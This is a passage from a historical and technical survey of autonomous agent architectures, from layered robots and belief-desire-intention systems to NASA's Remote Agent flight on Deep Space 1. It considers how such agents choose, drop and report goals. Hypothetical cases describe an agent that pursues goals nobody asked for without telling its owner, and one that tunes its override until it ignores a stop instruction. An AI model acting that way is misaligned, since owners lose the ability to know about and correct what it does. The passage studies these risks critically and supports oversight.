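A single sonar reading is enough to slow the robot down, but it takes a run of clear readings to speed it up again. This is because an echo usually means that something is there, but a missing echo doesn't prove that the way is clear.

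Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slow is 10 centimetres a second, each clear reading adds 5, and the maximum is 60. A smooth box in the far zone returns an echo only every third time. Alfred's speed goes 10, 15, 20, then back to 10, and never exceeds 20. If the robot set its speed by the latest reading alone, it would approach the box at 60 for two readings out of every three. However, under Alfred's rule, a sensor that often reports obstacles that aren't there would keep the robot moving slowly.

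The rule includes backing up because stopping was not always safe. By the time the motor current revealed a collision, the drive mechanism was already under strain, and stopping the motor would have kept it under strain.

Alfred entered two events at the 1993 robot contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. One person wrote all its contest code in three days. In the first event, robots had to escape from a furnished office when one of three doors opened, and then cross an area scattered with boxes. Alfred headed for each door in turn and gave up on it after a time limit, one of the simplest forms of cognizant failure. It came second, behind a robot from Stanford. In the other event, robots were given a map of a maze but not their starting position, and had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. Alfred followed the walls and recorded its turns until the deliberator found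 only one place on the map that matched them. It was the only robot to complete the event.

Alfred won with some outside help. It had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so the organisers allowed a signal to indicate when it was near one, and a person had to step in when a bug stopped the signal from working. Its closest rival, Carnegie Mellon's Xavier, worked out its position but then failed when a bug that had never appeared in testing crashed its path planner. Xavier's software had facilities for handling such errors, but the team hadn't had time to use them. The outcome fits the case for cognizant failure, but a single contest between very different machines can't prove it.

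### Who decides when to plan

3T and ATLANTIS have the same three layers but put different ones in charge. In 3T, the planner turns goals into a list of tasks, passes the list to the sequencer and monitors the results. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts the planner's calculations, can stop them early, and uses the results only as advice. Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, states the more general principle that stored information may guide a robot's actions but shouldn't control them directly, because immediate control needs the local sensors.

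Gat tested ATLANTIS on Robbie, an outdoor testbed for Mars rover technology. Robbie had to visit three places on a course of about 40 metres, without a map. It first planned to go in the order B, A, C. On the way to A it detected new obstacles, the deliberator calculated that C would now be easier to reach, and the sequencer changed course. In a harder simulated world, a robot collected rocks, photographed moving "martians" and kept itself refuelled. With two of three rock samples aboard, it turned back to base because the planner had calculated in the background that there wasn't enough fuel to fetch the third and return. The simulated system ran for more than 20 hours in total, eight of them in one stretch.

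Gat reports that an ATLANTIS robot still works without its deliberator, or planning layer. This is reassuring if the planner crashes, but the robot could also go on avoiding obstacles while doing an errand that no longer made sense.

Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, favours the ATLANTIS arrangement, which plans only on demand. This makes sense because planning requires a search that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. A good deal of useful unattended work needs no planner. Bryson notes that several 3T projects used only the lower two layers. One of these was Chip, a robot at the University of Chicago that picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials and ran for several hours without difficulty.

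Planning on demand works only if something recognises when a plan is needed. Suppose the firm uses ordinary scripts to pay routine invoices and calls the language model only for odd ones. The model then has few chances to start work nobody wanted, but it will never see a forged invoice that looks routine. If the model instead plans the whole day and hands out the tasks, as in 3T, it may spot the forgery, but it also decides what gets done. Some designs fall between these two. RAPs can call on a planner for specific answers, and the ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan, an arrangement engineers were already trying on spacecraft.

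AuRA, the Autonomous Robot Architecture from Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech, divides the work differently, planning before the robot moves and again if it gets stuck. *Planning to Behave*, by Arkin and MacKenzie, describes a planner that finds a route on a map, chooses a set of behaviours for each leg and sets their strengths. The behaviours push and pull the robot much as in Brooks's design, and they use no map or other stored model while it moves. If they can't reach the goal, the planner runs again, first with the map the robot has built along the way and then, if that fails, with the original one. A person could inspect the chosen behaviours beforehand but couldn't predict the exact path, because the behaviours' strengths change as the robot travels.

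### Where the layers came apart

Dividing a robot into layers created new ways for it to fail. The layers may have different information about the same situation. When the repair robot's sequencer moves the robot to another attachment point, the planner's schedule is wrong until the planner receives the update. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp wrote in 1995 that nobody yet knew how to synchronize fast reactions with slow planning, or had a principled method for turning sensor data into the symbols a planner needs. Part of the difficulty is dependence on context, which Hartley and Pipitone had already encountered. In an example from *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995), a short reading on a forward sensor might indicate a threat or the ticket counter the robot is trying to reach.

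The boundaries between layers were also less strict in practice. Alfred's response to collisions belonged in the sequencer by Gat's rules, but Gat put it in the controller because it had to be quick. Alfred's wandering routine was also written in the controller's language, although it stored information and made abrupt changes based on it.

Interactions between skills were another problem. In 3T, the sequencer could switch skills on and off in any combination, and 20 skills allow more than a million combinations, far too many to test. As in Brooks's robot, obstacle avoidance could be switched off, and then it gave no protection. ATLANTIS had a partial remedy. Each activity listed the resources it needed, such as the wheels or the camera, and the sequencer would not run conflicting activities at the same time. An interrupted activity also had to clean up after itself before giving up control.

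Finally, few of these systems could guarantee a response by a deadline. Most ran their rules as fast as possible in the hope, as Hexmoor and Kortenkamp put it, that this was fast enough. Bonasso and colleagues admit they could request a certain speed for a skill but couldn't enforce it, although none of their tasks had needed a guarantee.

### Rules that no language could enforce

Gat tried to build the controller's rules into a programming language called ALFA. It had no loops, so that a calculation couldn't run indefinitely, but it did have stored variables, which still let a programmer write any program. ALFA made the rules harder to break, but not impossible, and it also made some permitted things harder to do. In 1992 Gat presented ALFA as a strength of ATLANTIS. A few years later Gat had given it up for ordinary languages and "a little self-discipline", and judged that attempts to enforce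 the controller's rules through a language had been largely unsuccessful.

This admission matters for oversight. Someone who hears that a robot has a three-layer architecture still has to check the code to find out whether its controller is quick and whether its stored information expires.

Later robot software still divided its layers by speed and monitored each action, but the layers shared information differently. Some designers put a separate translator between the fast and slow parts. Others had the planner and the program that carries out its plans share one set of task descriptions, because two sets tended to contradict each other. In one such design, the program carrying out the plans queries the planner for advice at each decision, much as in ATLANTIS.

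Gat acknowledged that the three-layer architecture largely ignored learning, sensor processing and world modelling. Many recent robots are controlled mostly by a trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some still pair a slow network that interprets the scene with a fast one that drives the joints. But engineers cannot attach an expiry date to what such a network retains from one moment to the next, because it isn't stored as a labelled value. The network also may not detect its own failures. If it was trained only to produce the next movement, it will go on producing movements after the robot has dropped the cup, so its designers have to train it to detect failures or add something that does.

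## Programs that choose and drop their own goals, from 1987

The sequencer in a three-layer robot could switch methods, but a person or the planner above it usually chose the goal. A machine that works unattended for long periods must also decide whether to keep an old goal and whether to adopt a new one. Much of the research on these decisions began with a philosopher's account of how people plan.

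### Intention as commitment

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, argued in a 1987 book that an intention is more than a strong desire because it commits the person who has it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for computer agents. The paper starts from a problem that robots like Shakey had, which is that the world may change while the agent is still thinking.

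Suppose someone intends to go to a meeting this afternoon. They then have to work out how to get there and avoid anything that clashes with the meeting, but they can plan the rest of the day assuming they will be there. This saves a lot of thinking, provided they don't keep reconsidering whether to go. Bratman and colleagues therefore want an agent's plans to be fairly stable. They also want plans to be partial, because planning the distant future in detail is often wasted effort. Someone can decide to buy a book on the way home and choose the route and credit card later.

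In this design, one part of the program looks for ways to carry out existing plans, and another looks for threats and opportunities in the surroundings. A filter discards any option that clashes with an existing plan, so the agent spends no time weighing it. A few of these options are too important to discard, so the agent also has an override, a set of conditions under which it must reconsider the plan.

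Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious if it reconsiders its plan when a conflicting option comes up, and bold if it carries on with the plan. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets out to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is simply turned down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves the cost of a tube |
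| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the decision took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but will probably fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the time was wasted |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important jobs | Carries on | Yes |

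No override can handle every case correctly. If Rosie reconsiders less often, it wastes less time but misses more improvements. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option.

The examples leave out the robot's owner. A bold agent that treats a message from the owner as one more option to filter may discard it. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation. That is sensible for choices about picture tubes, but an agent whose owner often interrupted it over trifles could end up ignoring an instruction to stop. The agent should not be able to adjust how it responds to that instruction.

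### The Procedural Reasoning System

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described a similar working program, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Georgeff and Lansky developed it at SRI, where Shakey had been built, and used it to control a newer robot called Flakey. PRS became the model for belief-desire-intention systems. Beliefs, desires and intentions are ordinary data in these systems, despite their psychological names. Beliefs are entries in a database about the current state of the world, desires are the goals the system might pursue, and intentions are the procedures it has chosen and begun.

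PRS has a library of procedures. Each has an invocation condition, which specifies when the procedure is useful, and a body, which consists mostly of subgoals. A goal may be to make something true, to test whether it is true or to keep it true. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out the cycle that such a system repeats:

1. Read the list of new events and find the procedures that apply.
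2. Choose among them.
3. Add the chosen ones to the intentions.
4. Carry out the next action, if one is due.
5. Collect any new events from outside.
6. Drop the goals and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

Georgeff and Lansky imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. The astronaut asks for a wrench, which creates a goal. A procedure for reaching a destination matches the goal, and its subgoals are to plan a route, leave the room and follow the route. The route is coarse, such as "go to the end of the corridor, turn right, third room on the left", and other procedures fill in the details of each leg when the robot reaches it.

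Halfway along the corridor, the robot detects a warning light for one of the station's jets. This adds a belief to the database, which matches the invocation condition of a fault-handling procedure. PRS now has two goals it can't pursue at once. A special procedure that works on the system's own goals and intentions ranks fixing the jet above fetching the wrench. The robot suspends the errand, diagnoses and corrects the fault, then goes back to fetching the wrench.

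The real Flakey planned a path to another room, navigated the corridors, avoided obstacles and stopped when something completely blocked its way. It also interrupted its work to diagnose the jet using actual space shuttle procedures, although a person had typed the warning at a keyboard. This was a good demonstration of switching goals, but it involved one well-understood emergency, and the programmers had already written the response.

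In the scenario, nobody asked the robot to repair the jet, and the astronaut hears about the repair only at the end, after waiting for a wrench that didn't come. The robot could easily have sent a short message when it changed goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argue that members of a team must be aware of the state of the whole effort. An owner who doesn't know that an agent has put a goal aside will assume the agent is still working on it.

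### When to drop a goal

The last two steps of the cycle correspond to a well-known theory of commitment. In Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), an agent with a persistent goal must keep it until the agent believes either that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe this as fanatical commitment. A milder version, relativized commitment, also lets the agent drop the goal when some other specified condition holds, such as the loss of the original reason for it. If p is the goal, q is the reason for it and Bel(x) means that the agent believes x, the agent may drop p once

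Bel(p) or Bel(p will never be true) or Bel(not q)

Suppose the invoice agent adopts the goal of paying the printer by Friday because the printer has threatened to halt deliveries. It can drop the goal if the bank confirms the payment or the printer's account no longer exists. It should also drop it if the printer agrees to wait until next month. A fanatical agent would pay on Friday anyway, because the bill is unpaid and can still be paid.

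Rao and Georgeff's published cycle has steps for dropping achieved goals and impossible ones, but no separate step for dropping goals whose reason no longer holds. A designer who copies the cycle has to add that check, and the agent can perform it only if it stored the reason along with the goal.

All three conditions also depend on what the agent believes, so it keeps the goal if a payment goes unrecorded, and drops the goal before the printer has the money if it receives a false report of success.

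In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out logical faults in the theory. One was that an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, fix this by tying each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack who strikes a tree twice expects a deeper cut from the second blow. This suggests a test for the invoice agent. Before it pays a supplier the same amount again, it should have to identify a second bill that the payment will settle. If it can't, the payment is probably a duplicate.

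Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by what can make them give up a commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the commitment. A single-minded agent accepts changes to its beliefs, and an open-minded agent accepts changes to both. If its owner no longer wants to pay the printer, a single-minded agent may have no reason to stop, because the facts about the bill haven't changed. An agent that works for somebody else should be open-minded at least about that person's wishes.

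Single-mindedness can still be useful. Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent in charge of the landing order kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. When the wind changed, OASIS kept the old order as long as every aircraft could still meet its scheduled time, whereas standard decision theory would have called for recalculating the whole order.

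### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

To find out how often an agent should reconsider, researchers needed a world whose rate of change they could control. Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) provided one, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent works, so a hole may vanish before the agent reaches it.

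Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better because they dropped hopeless goals and pursued new opportunities. The longer each reconsideration takes, the less often it is worthwhile.

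Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The agent now had to maintain its fuel supply, could build stockpiles of tiles, and scored more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock. One tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

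More committed agents generally scored higher. The gap between the most and least committed was small in the slowest worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. On a scale of change from 1 to 60, the difference was clearest at 20, with a t statistic of 7.0 (the difference divided by its estimated random error). At 1 and 60 the statistic was only 1.1 and 0.7, too low to rule out chance. In the slowest world the agents had time to think and sometimes completed every task, while in the fastest world both the most and least committed did badly. At speeds in between, commitment saved valuable time, but the committed agent also lost more by ignoring new opportunities as the pace rose.

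Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which the least committed agent performed best. This may be because Pollack's committed agents could still reconsider when something important enough triggered the override, which made them less rigid than an agent that always finishes its plan. If that explains the results, the better design is a committed agent with a well-chosen list of exceptions.

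A rough calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose each check of a goal takes c minutes, goals become pointless at an average rate of r per minute, and the agent checks every k minutes. A goal that becomes pointless wastes k/2 minutes on average before the next check, so the share of time lost is about

c/k + rk/2

which is smallest when k = √(2c/r). If a check takes half a minute and a goal becomes pointless every 400 minutes on average, the agent should check every 20 minutes. If the world changes four times as fast, it should check every 10 minutes. If each check takes four times as long, it should check only every 40 minutes.

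Later researchers defined an ideal policy, under which an agent reconsiders its intentions whenever, and only when, doing so would change them. No real agent can follow this policy exactly, for the reason Bratman and colleagues gave, but it is a useful standard for judging simpler policies. In some designs, the agent estimates as it runs whether more deliberation is worth the time, so the designer doesn't have to fix one level of boldness in advance.

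These results apply only partly to the invoice agent. In Tileworld, a mistake loses the agent points and time, and another hole soon appears. The formula above also counts only lost minutes. If the invoice agent is about to make a payment it can't reverse, it should check the goal right before paying, even if it checked two minutes ago. Checking a bank balance or the latest mail takes little effort and could prevent £1,800 from going to the wrong place.

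### Where new goals come from

Most goals in PRS came from a request or from another goal, as when fetching a wrench led to leaving a room. The jet repair, however, came from a belief. Georgeff and Lansky explain that some procedures run because a certain fact has become known, and that these procedures serve an unstated goal such as "remain safe". The programmer chose such goals in advance, but the robot's surroundings determined when it acted on them.

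Research on motivated agents makes those lasting concerns explicit. The designer gives the agent a few motivations whose strengths rise and fall with circumstances, and the agent forms a goal when a motivation becomes strong enough. In Pollack's Tileworld, for example, the motivation to refuel could grow as the tank empties, until the agent adopts the goal of visiting the filling station. Such a rule works well if the designer measures the right thing. If the owner wants the invoice agent to keep suppliers happy, and the agent measures their unhappiness by counting complaints in the mail, it will tend to pay whoever complains most. A dishonest supplier could easily exploit this.

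In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed a more general way to form goals. Along with its plan, the agent keeps a list of what it expects to happen. It repeatedly checks for discrepancies between these expectations and what it observes, looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides how the new goal fits with its existing ones. Shakey's PLANEX also compared the world with a plan, but it responded to any mismatch by finding another way to reach the same goal, whereas an agent with goal-driven autonomy can switch to a different goal.

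Suppose the invoice agent starts with £6,000 in the firm's account and pays a phone bill of £400. It expects a balance of £5,600 but finds £3,200. The missing £2,400 matches the rent, so the agent concludes that the landlord has collected it early. It forms the goal of cancelling the rent transfer scheduled for the first of the month, so that the firm doesn't pay twice. It also has £3,000 of supplier bills to pay tomorrow, which would leave only £200, so it puts the new goal first and postpones the suppliers.

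Each step is reasonable, and an agent that just paid each bill on its list could have emptied the account. But if the missing £2,400 was a refund to a customer, the agent is about to leave the rent unpaid. If it had blamed fraud, it might have tried to freeze the account. The agent's goal depends on its explanation, and here the only evidence for that explanation is a matching amount. It would be safer for the agent to start with the goal of finding out more, for example by looking up who received the money, which would take a few seconds and change nothing in the account.

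### Goals that outlive their purpose, conflict or pile up

An agent that creates goals also needs a reliable way to drop them. Storing the reason for each goal helps, but if the owner settles the matter by phone, the reason will still look valid to the agent. Expiry dates would eventually remove such goals, along with some that the owner still wanted.

Subgoals may also conflict with what the owner wants. The filter in Bratman and colleagues' design compares a new option with the agent's own plans and beliefs, so it can't detect a conflict with a preference that nobody recorded. Some conflicts appear only once the agent has filled in the details. Bratman and colleagues observe that someone's plan to spend all their cash at lunch conflicts with their plan to buy a book only once they decide to pay for the book in cash. An owner might likewise approve the goal of settling the printer's account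 but object strongly when the agent decides to use an overdraft. The agent therefore needs to check each subgoal as it adds it, as well as the original goal.

Goal lists can also grow. If the invoice agent forms three new goals a day and finishes two, it will have 30 left over after a month. Checking every pair for conflicts would then take 435 comparisons, and 1,770 after two months. Limiting the number of goals keeps this manageable, but the agent then needs a rule for which goals to leave out. If it always drops the least urgent one, it may put off the tax return until the return is late.

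The most obvious remedy is to have a person approve each new goal. Belief-desire-intention systems suit this fairly well because they store goals and intentions as separate items that a person can read. Rao and Georgeff list communication with people as one reason for storing them that way. In one air-combat simulation, replacing program code with readable plans cut the time to change a tactic from two months to less than a day.

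Even so, a list of goals leaves out things an approver would want to know. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper describes an agent that intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. Their logic deliberately leaves the pain out of the agent's goals, which is correct as an account of intention. But an owner who read only the goals would not learn about the pain. Similarly, the goal of postponing the supplier bills would not include the late fees, even if the agent had predicted them. A request for approval should therefore include the expected side effects and the explanation that led to the goal.

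Approval also takes up people's time. If the invoice agent forms a new goal in one run out of four, it will make 12 requests a day, about nine of them when nobody is at work. The owner could require approval only for goals that involve spending money or cancelling something, and let the agent pursue harmless goals, such as looking up a payment, without asking. The agent would still need a rule for requests that nobody answers, and if the rule is to go ahead anyway, the approval step only delays the agent. Approval also doesn't settle when the agent should act on a goal. Dias Ferreira proposed an "activation gate" for that purpose in 2026.

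## Spacecraft that plan for themselves and call for help, from 1995

Asking a person to approve every new goal is close to impossible in deep space, where a question and its answer can take hours and operators may have an antenna pointed at the spacecraft only once or twice a week. In 1995 NASA researchers began developing Remote Agent, a program that would let a spacecraft plan its own work between contacts. It flew in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, an ion-propelled probe that NASA had launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies. Another of the twelve, the Beacon Monitor, used a simple radio tone to show operators how soon the spacecraft needed their attention.

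### Goals in place of commands

Operators usually control a spacecraft with a long list of timed commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) explains that a large and highly skilled team prepares each list and checks it against every known limit of the spacecraft. Remote Agent's operators sent goals instead. The flight's main scenario had only two, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000): spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run the engine for at most 12 hours.

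Remote Agent had four parts. A mission manager stored the goals for the whole mission and selected those for the next few days. A planner turned them into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software and checked the results. A diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the hardware's condition. The planner, executive and flight software correspond roughly to the layers of a three-layer robot. Gat had worked on an early prototype of Remote Agent.

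Deep Space 1 had to photograph certain asteroids to work out its orbit. The planner queried the navigation software for a list of suitable ones and scheduled the pictures. Its model of the spacecraft included a rule that the camera must point at whatever it photographs, so the planner added the necessary turns. Another rule prohibited pictures while the engine was running. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute and could include a time for making the next one. The operators had not individually requested any of these turns, pictures or planning sessions.

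The executive treated a goal as a condition to maintain for a set period. If the plan required a device to be on from noon until two and the device shut off at one, the executive would switch it back on.

### Diagnosis and repair

Livingstone monitored every command the executive sent. It used a model of the hardware to predict the next sensor readings, then compared them with the actual ones. If they differed, it looked for the most likely fault that would explain the difference.

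In one of the team's scenarios, the spacecraft is pointing slightly the wrong way. Livingstone concludes that one of two thruster valves has stuck shut, but it can't determine which. Switching to a different steering mode solves the problem in either case. The invoice agent that blamed its landlord for a missing £2,400 could likewise have looked for a step that made sense whatever the explanation.

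The software handled faults at two levels. For a small fault, Livingstone recommended a remedy, such as resetting a device or repeating a command, and the executive carried it out while the original task stayed open. The planner left spare time in the schedule for this. If no remedies were left, the executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the damage. On most missions, a fault would have stopped work until people on the ground dealt with it, except during a few critical manoeuvres.

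### Six levels of control

The designers wanted to show mission staff that adopting Remote Agent was not an all-or-nothing choice. Bernard and colleagues describe six ways to command it:

| Level | What people prepare on the ground | What happens on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands for immediate use | The flight software carries them out without the executive |
| 2 | A sequence of commands | The executive carries it out |
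| 3 | A complete plan | The executive follows it as a script |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | The planner confirms it and passes it to the executive |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | The planner fills in the rest |
| 6 | Goals only | The planner writes the whole plan |

The team planned to begin with a 12-hour run at level 3 and move to level 6 after that went well. The lower levels remained available during a run at level 6, so operators could still send a single command without shutting the agent down.

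The operators and the planner worked from the same list of goals, the mission profile, which operators could edit by radio. Operators could also insert a particular task, which the planner treated as another goal, checking it against the model and adding any missing supporting tasks. They could also correct Livingstone's record of the hardware. In one scenario, a camera switch jams and later recovers, and ground staff update the record so that the agent can go back to turning the camera off. Language-model agents often lack a check like the planner's. If an owner adds a note that a bill is in dispute, the payment may stay on the schedule because nothing compares the note with the schedule.

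The ground team had several displays for following the agent. One listed events as text, another showed the tasks in the plan as coloured bars, with overdue ones in a separate colour, and a third showed the state of the hardware as a diagram. The spacecraft's operators were least comfortable with the planner, so the developers ran an identical one on the ground to predict what the one in space would do. They also produced a list of expected actions so that the right specialists could be at their desks. The agent's components sent regular messages to show that they were still running. All this took an average of only 10 bits of data a second. The coloured bars could mislead people when some of the data went missing.

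### Testing an agent that writes its own plans

Engineers can rehearse a conventional command list in full before sending it. Remote Agent could produce far too many plans to rehearse them all, and the most realistic test equipment was scarce. One facility allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore ran hundreds of tests on cheap simulators that could skip idle time, six of the most likely or most damaging fault scenarios on a better simulator, and little beyond the normal scenarios on the equipment most like the spacecraft. Nayak and colleagues report that they found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months.

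The tests still missed some problems. The planner's tests assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The test generator covered every pair of settings but missed a failure that depended on three: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photographs and the length of the first turn. In the last months before the flight, the team kept finding cases in which the planner worked correctly but ran out of time.

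There wasn't enough time left to test everything again, so the team concentrated on when the agent might have to replan. A fault could force a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day run. The team identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. The tests exposed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened.

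The developers also became reluctant to fix bugs, because each fix altered a program they had already tested. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a bug in place and keep the flight away from the conditions that triggered it.

The main protection was a single command that would disable Remote Agent completely, and it didn't depend on finding every bug. Either the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could send it. A small program in the flight software handled all the agent's messages and, on receiving the command, cut them off before stopping the agent. The team set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the ordinary fault protection. If the agent took too long over a repair, the fault protection would shut it down and take over.

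### The engine that stayed on

On 6 May 1999, shortly before the experiment was due to begin, an unrelated fault sent Deep Space 1 into a protective state. Recovery took about a week and left only the week of 17 May for Remote Agent. The mission's managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial and go straight to a two-day run at level 6.

The run began on Monday 17 May, with confirmation reaching Earth at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The team was soon alarmed to see the planner searching for a plan differently from its copy on the ground. The difference was harmless. The spacecraft had a different file of asteroids, so its planner was solving a slightly different problem. The plan it produced was correct, but Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomy.

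The agent then handled a simulated jammed camera switch, made a new plan, took its photographs and started the engine. At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the agent should have turned the engine off by then and hadn't. Remote Agent was still running, its telemetry otherwise looked healthy, and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The agent had stopped carrying out its plan altogether. The telemetry ruled out the most likely explanations, which were that it had abandoned the plan or had failed to send just one command. The team used low-level commands to gather more information, then ended the run.

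By late afternoon they had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer works through in parallel. The programmers had left out a protection that would have kept two of them from interfering with each other. If these two threads reached a certain point in the reverse of their usual order, each waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue, which is called a deadlock. They had reached that point thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock.

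Thousands of clean runs are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs. An agent that wakes 48 times a day would meet that fault about once every three weeks.

People noticed this failure because they knew what the agent was supposed to do and roughly when. A liveness signal couldn't have revealed it, because the program was still running. The owner of the invoice agent could have software check for expected actions in the same way, and raise an alarm if the rent hasn't left the account by noon on the first of the month. The check has to run outside the agent, or the same deadlock could stop both.

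### A second run without the repair

The team quickly wrote a repair. They also designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% or so of their objectives. They tested both overnight in about ten hours. On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the new run but refused to send the repair, because it had not been tested enough.

Leaving the executive unchanged was probably the right decision. The deadlock was rare, the team had rehearsed what to do if it happened again, and the new run was short. A hurried change might have introduced a fault that nobody knew how to handle. This argument would be much weaker for an agent that runs for months, since even a rare fault becomes likely with enough repetition.

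During the second run, on Friday 21 May, a message about the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the agent as the engine was starting. Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, which was correct given what it had received, but its record of the engine no longer matched the real engine. The mismatch did no harm, and the agent completed the rest of the run. Brooks's robots could tolerate lost messages because another sensor reading soon followed. Remote Agent had no such regular updates, and its designers had known about this weakness but considered it outside the scope of the experiment.

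Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs met all their objectives and that the total cost since 1995 was $8 million. Most of the objectives required Remote Agent to demonstrate an ability, such as replanning after a failure, and the planned faults were simulated. The flight is good evidence that an agent can run a spacecraft from a few goals, but two runs are little evidence of how often it would fail.

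### Four tones

Remote Agent reduced the need for instructions from Earth, but somebody still had to check that the spacecraft was well. That normally meant booking one of the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network for hours to collect data that nearly always showed nothing wrong. With the Beacon Monitor, software on board assessed the spacecraft's condition and selected one of four radio tones. A smaller antenna could pick up the tone, usually within 15 minutes. DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, define the signals as follows:

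| Signal | Meaning | When to make contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | No need |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened, such as a device resetting itself | When convenient |
| Important | The spacecraft could deteriorate or lose data, for example because its memory is nearly full | Within a certain time |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft can't recover alone | Immediately |
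| No tone | The system is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault has prevented the signal | Depends on the mission |

JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* suggests that the two middle tones might mean that contact is needed within a month and within a week. DeCoste and colleagues insist that people should think of a tone as a request and not as a small amount of data, because someone could always argue for a little more data.

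When people did contact the spacecraft, it sent a summary of what had happened since the last contact. The summary began with an overview, followed by detailed readings from around the time of each alarm, then snapshots of all the sensors, taken about every 15 minutes. An engineer could therefore look at the problems first instead of searching through weeks of normal readings. An always-on agent's morning report could sensibly follow the same order.

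### Setting the alarms

Each alarm had an upper and a lower limit for a sensor, and the right limits depended on what the spacecraft was doing. A temperature that was normal during a turn might indicate a problem during cruising. The software therefore had separate limits for different activities. But when the Beacon team asked the spacecraft's engineers for limits, the engineers generally gave them one set and said to use it for every activity.

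The first attempts produced a lot of false alarms. Many limits were in physical units while the stored readings were raw numbers. Another piece of software misread raw values of 128 or more as negative, so 140 became −116, and a permitted range of 100 to 150 was impossible to enter. Some sensor readings then drifted past their limits because the spacecraft was getting colder as it moved away from the Sun. The software also sampled the sensors once a second, far more often than engineers on the ground were used to, and it picked up brief peaks they had never seen.

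A program called ELMER calculated limits that changed with conditions, using a statistical network trained on readings from normal operation. In an 81-day comparison, these limits followed the gradual drift of a solar panel's temperature much more closely than the fixed limits did. In ground tests, ELMER also detected a heater turning on unexpectedly, although no one had set it up to look for that.

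In flight, ELMER had only enough memory to monitor ten temperature sensors. It raised three alarms during the main mission. Two were false alarms caused by turning the spacecraft to take photographs, and DeCoste and colleagues couldn't explain the third. Three alarms are too few to judge the method by. A system trained on past behaviour will tend to flag anything new, even if it was planned.

The tones worked well. In three tests in April 1999, software on board chose a tone and the engineer on the ground had to identify it without being told which it was. The detector was right each time, but the tone was "interesting" in all three tests. The urgent tone was meant to go out automatically whenever fault protection put the spacecraft into standby. This feature was on board but nobody ever enabled it, so even the real emergency of 6 May didn't test it.

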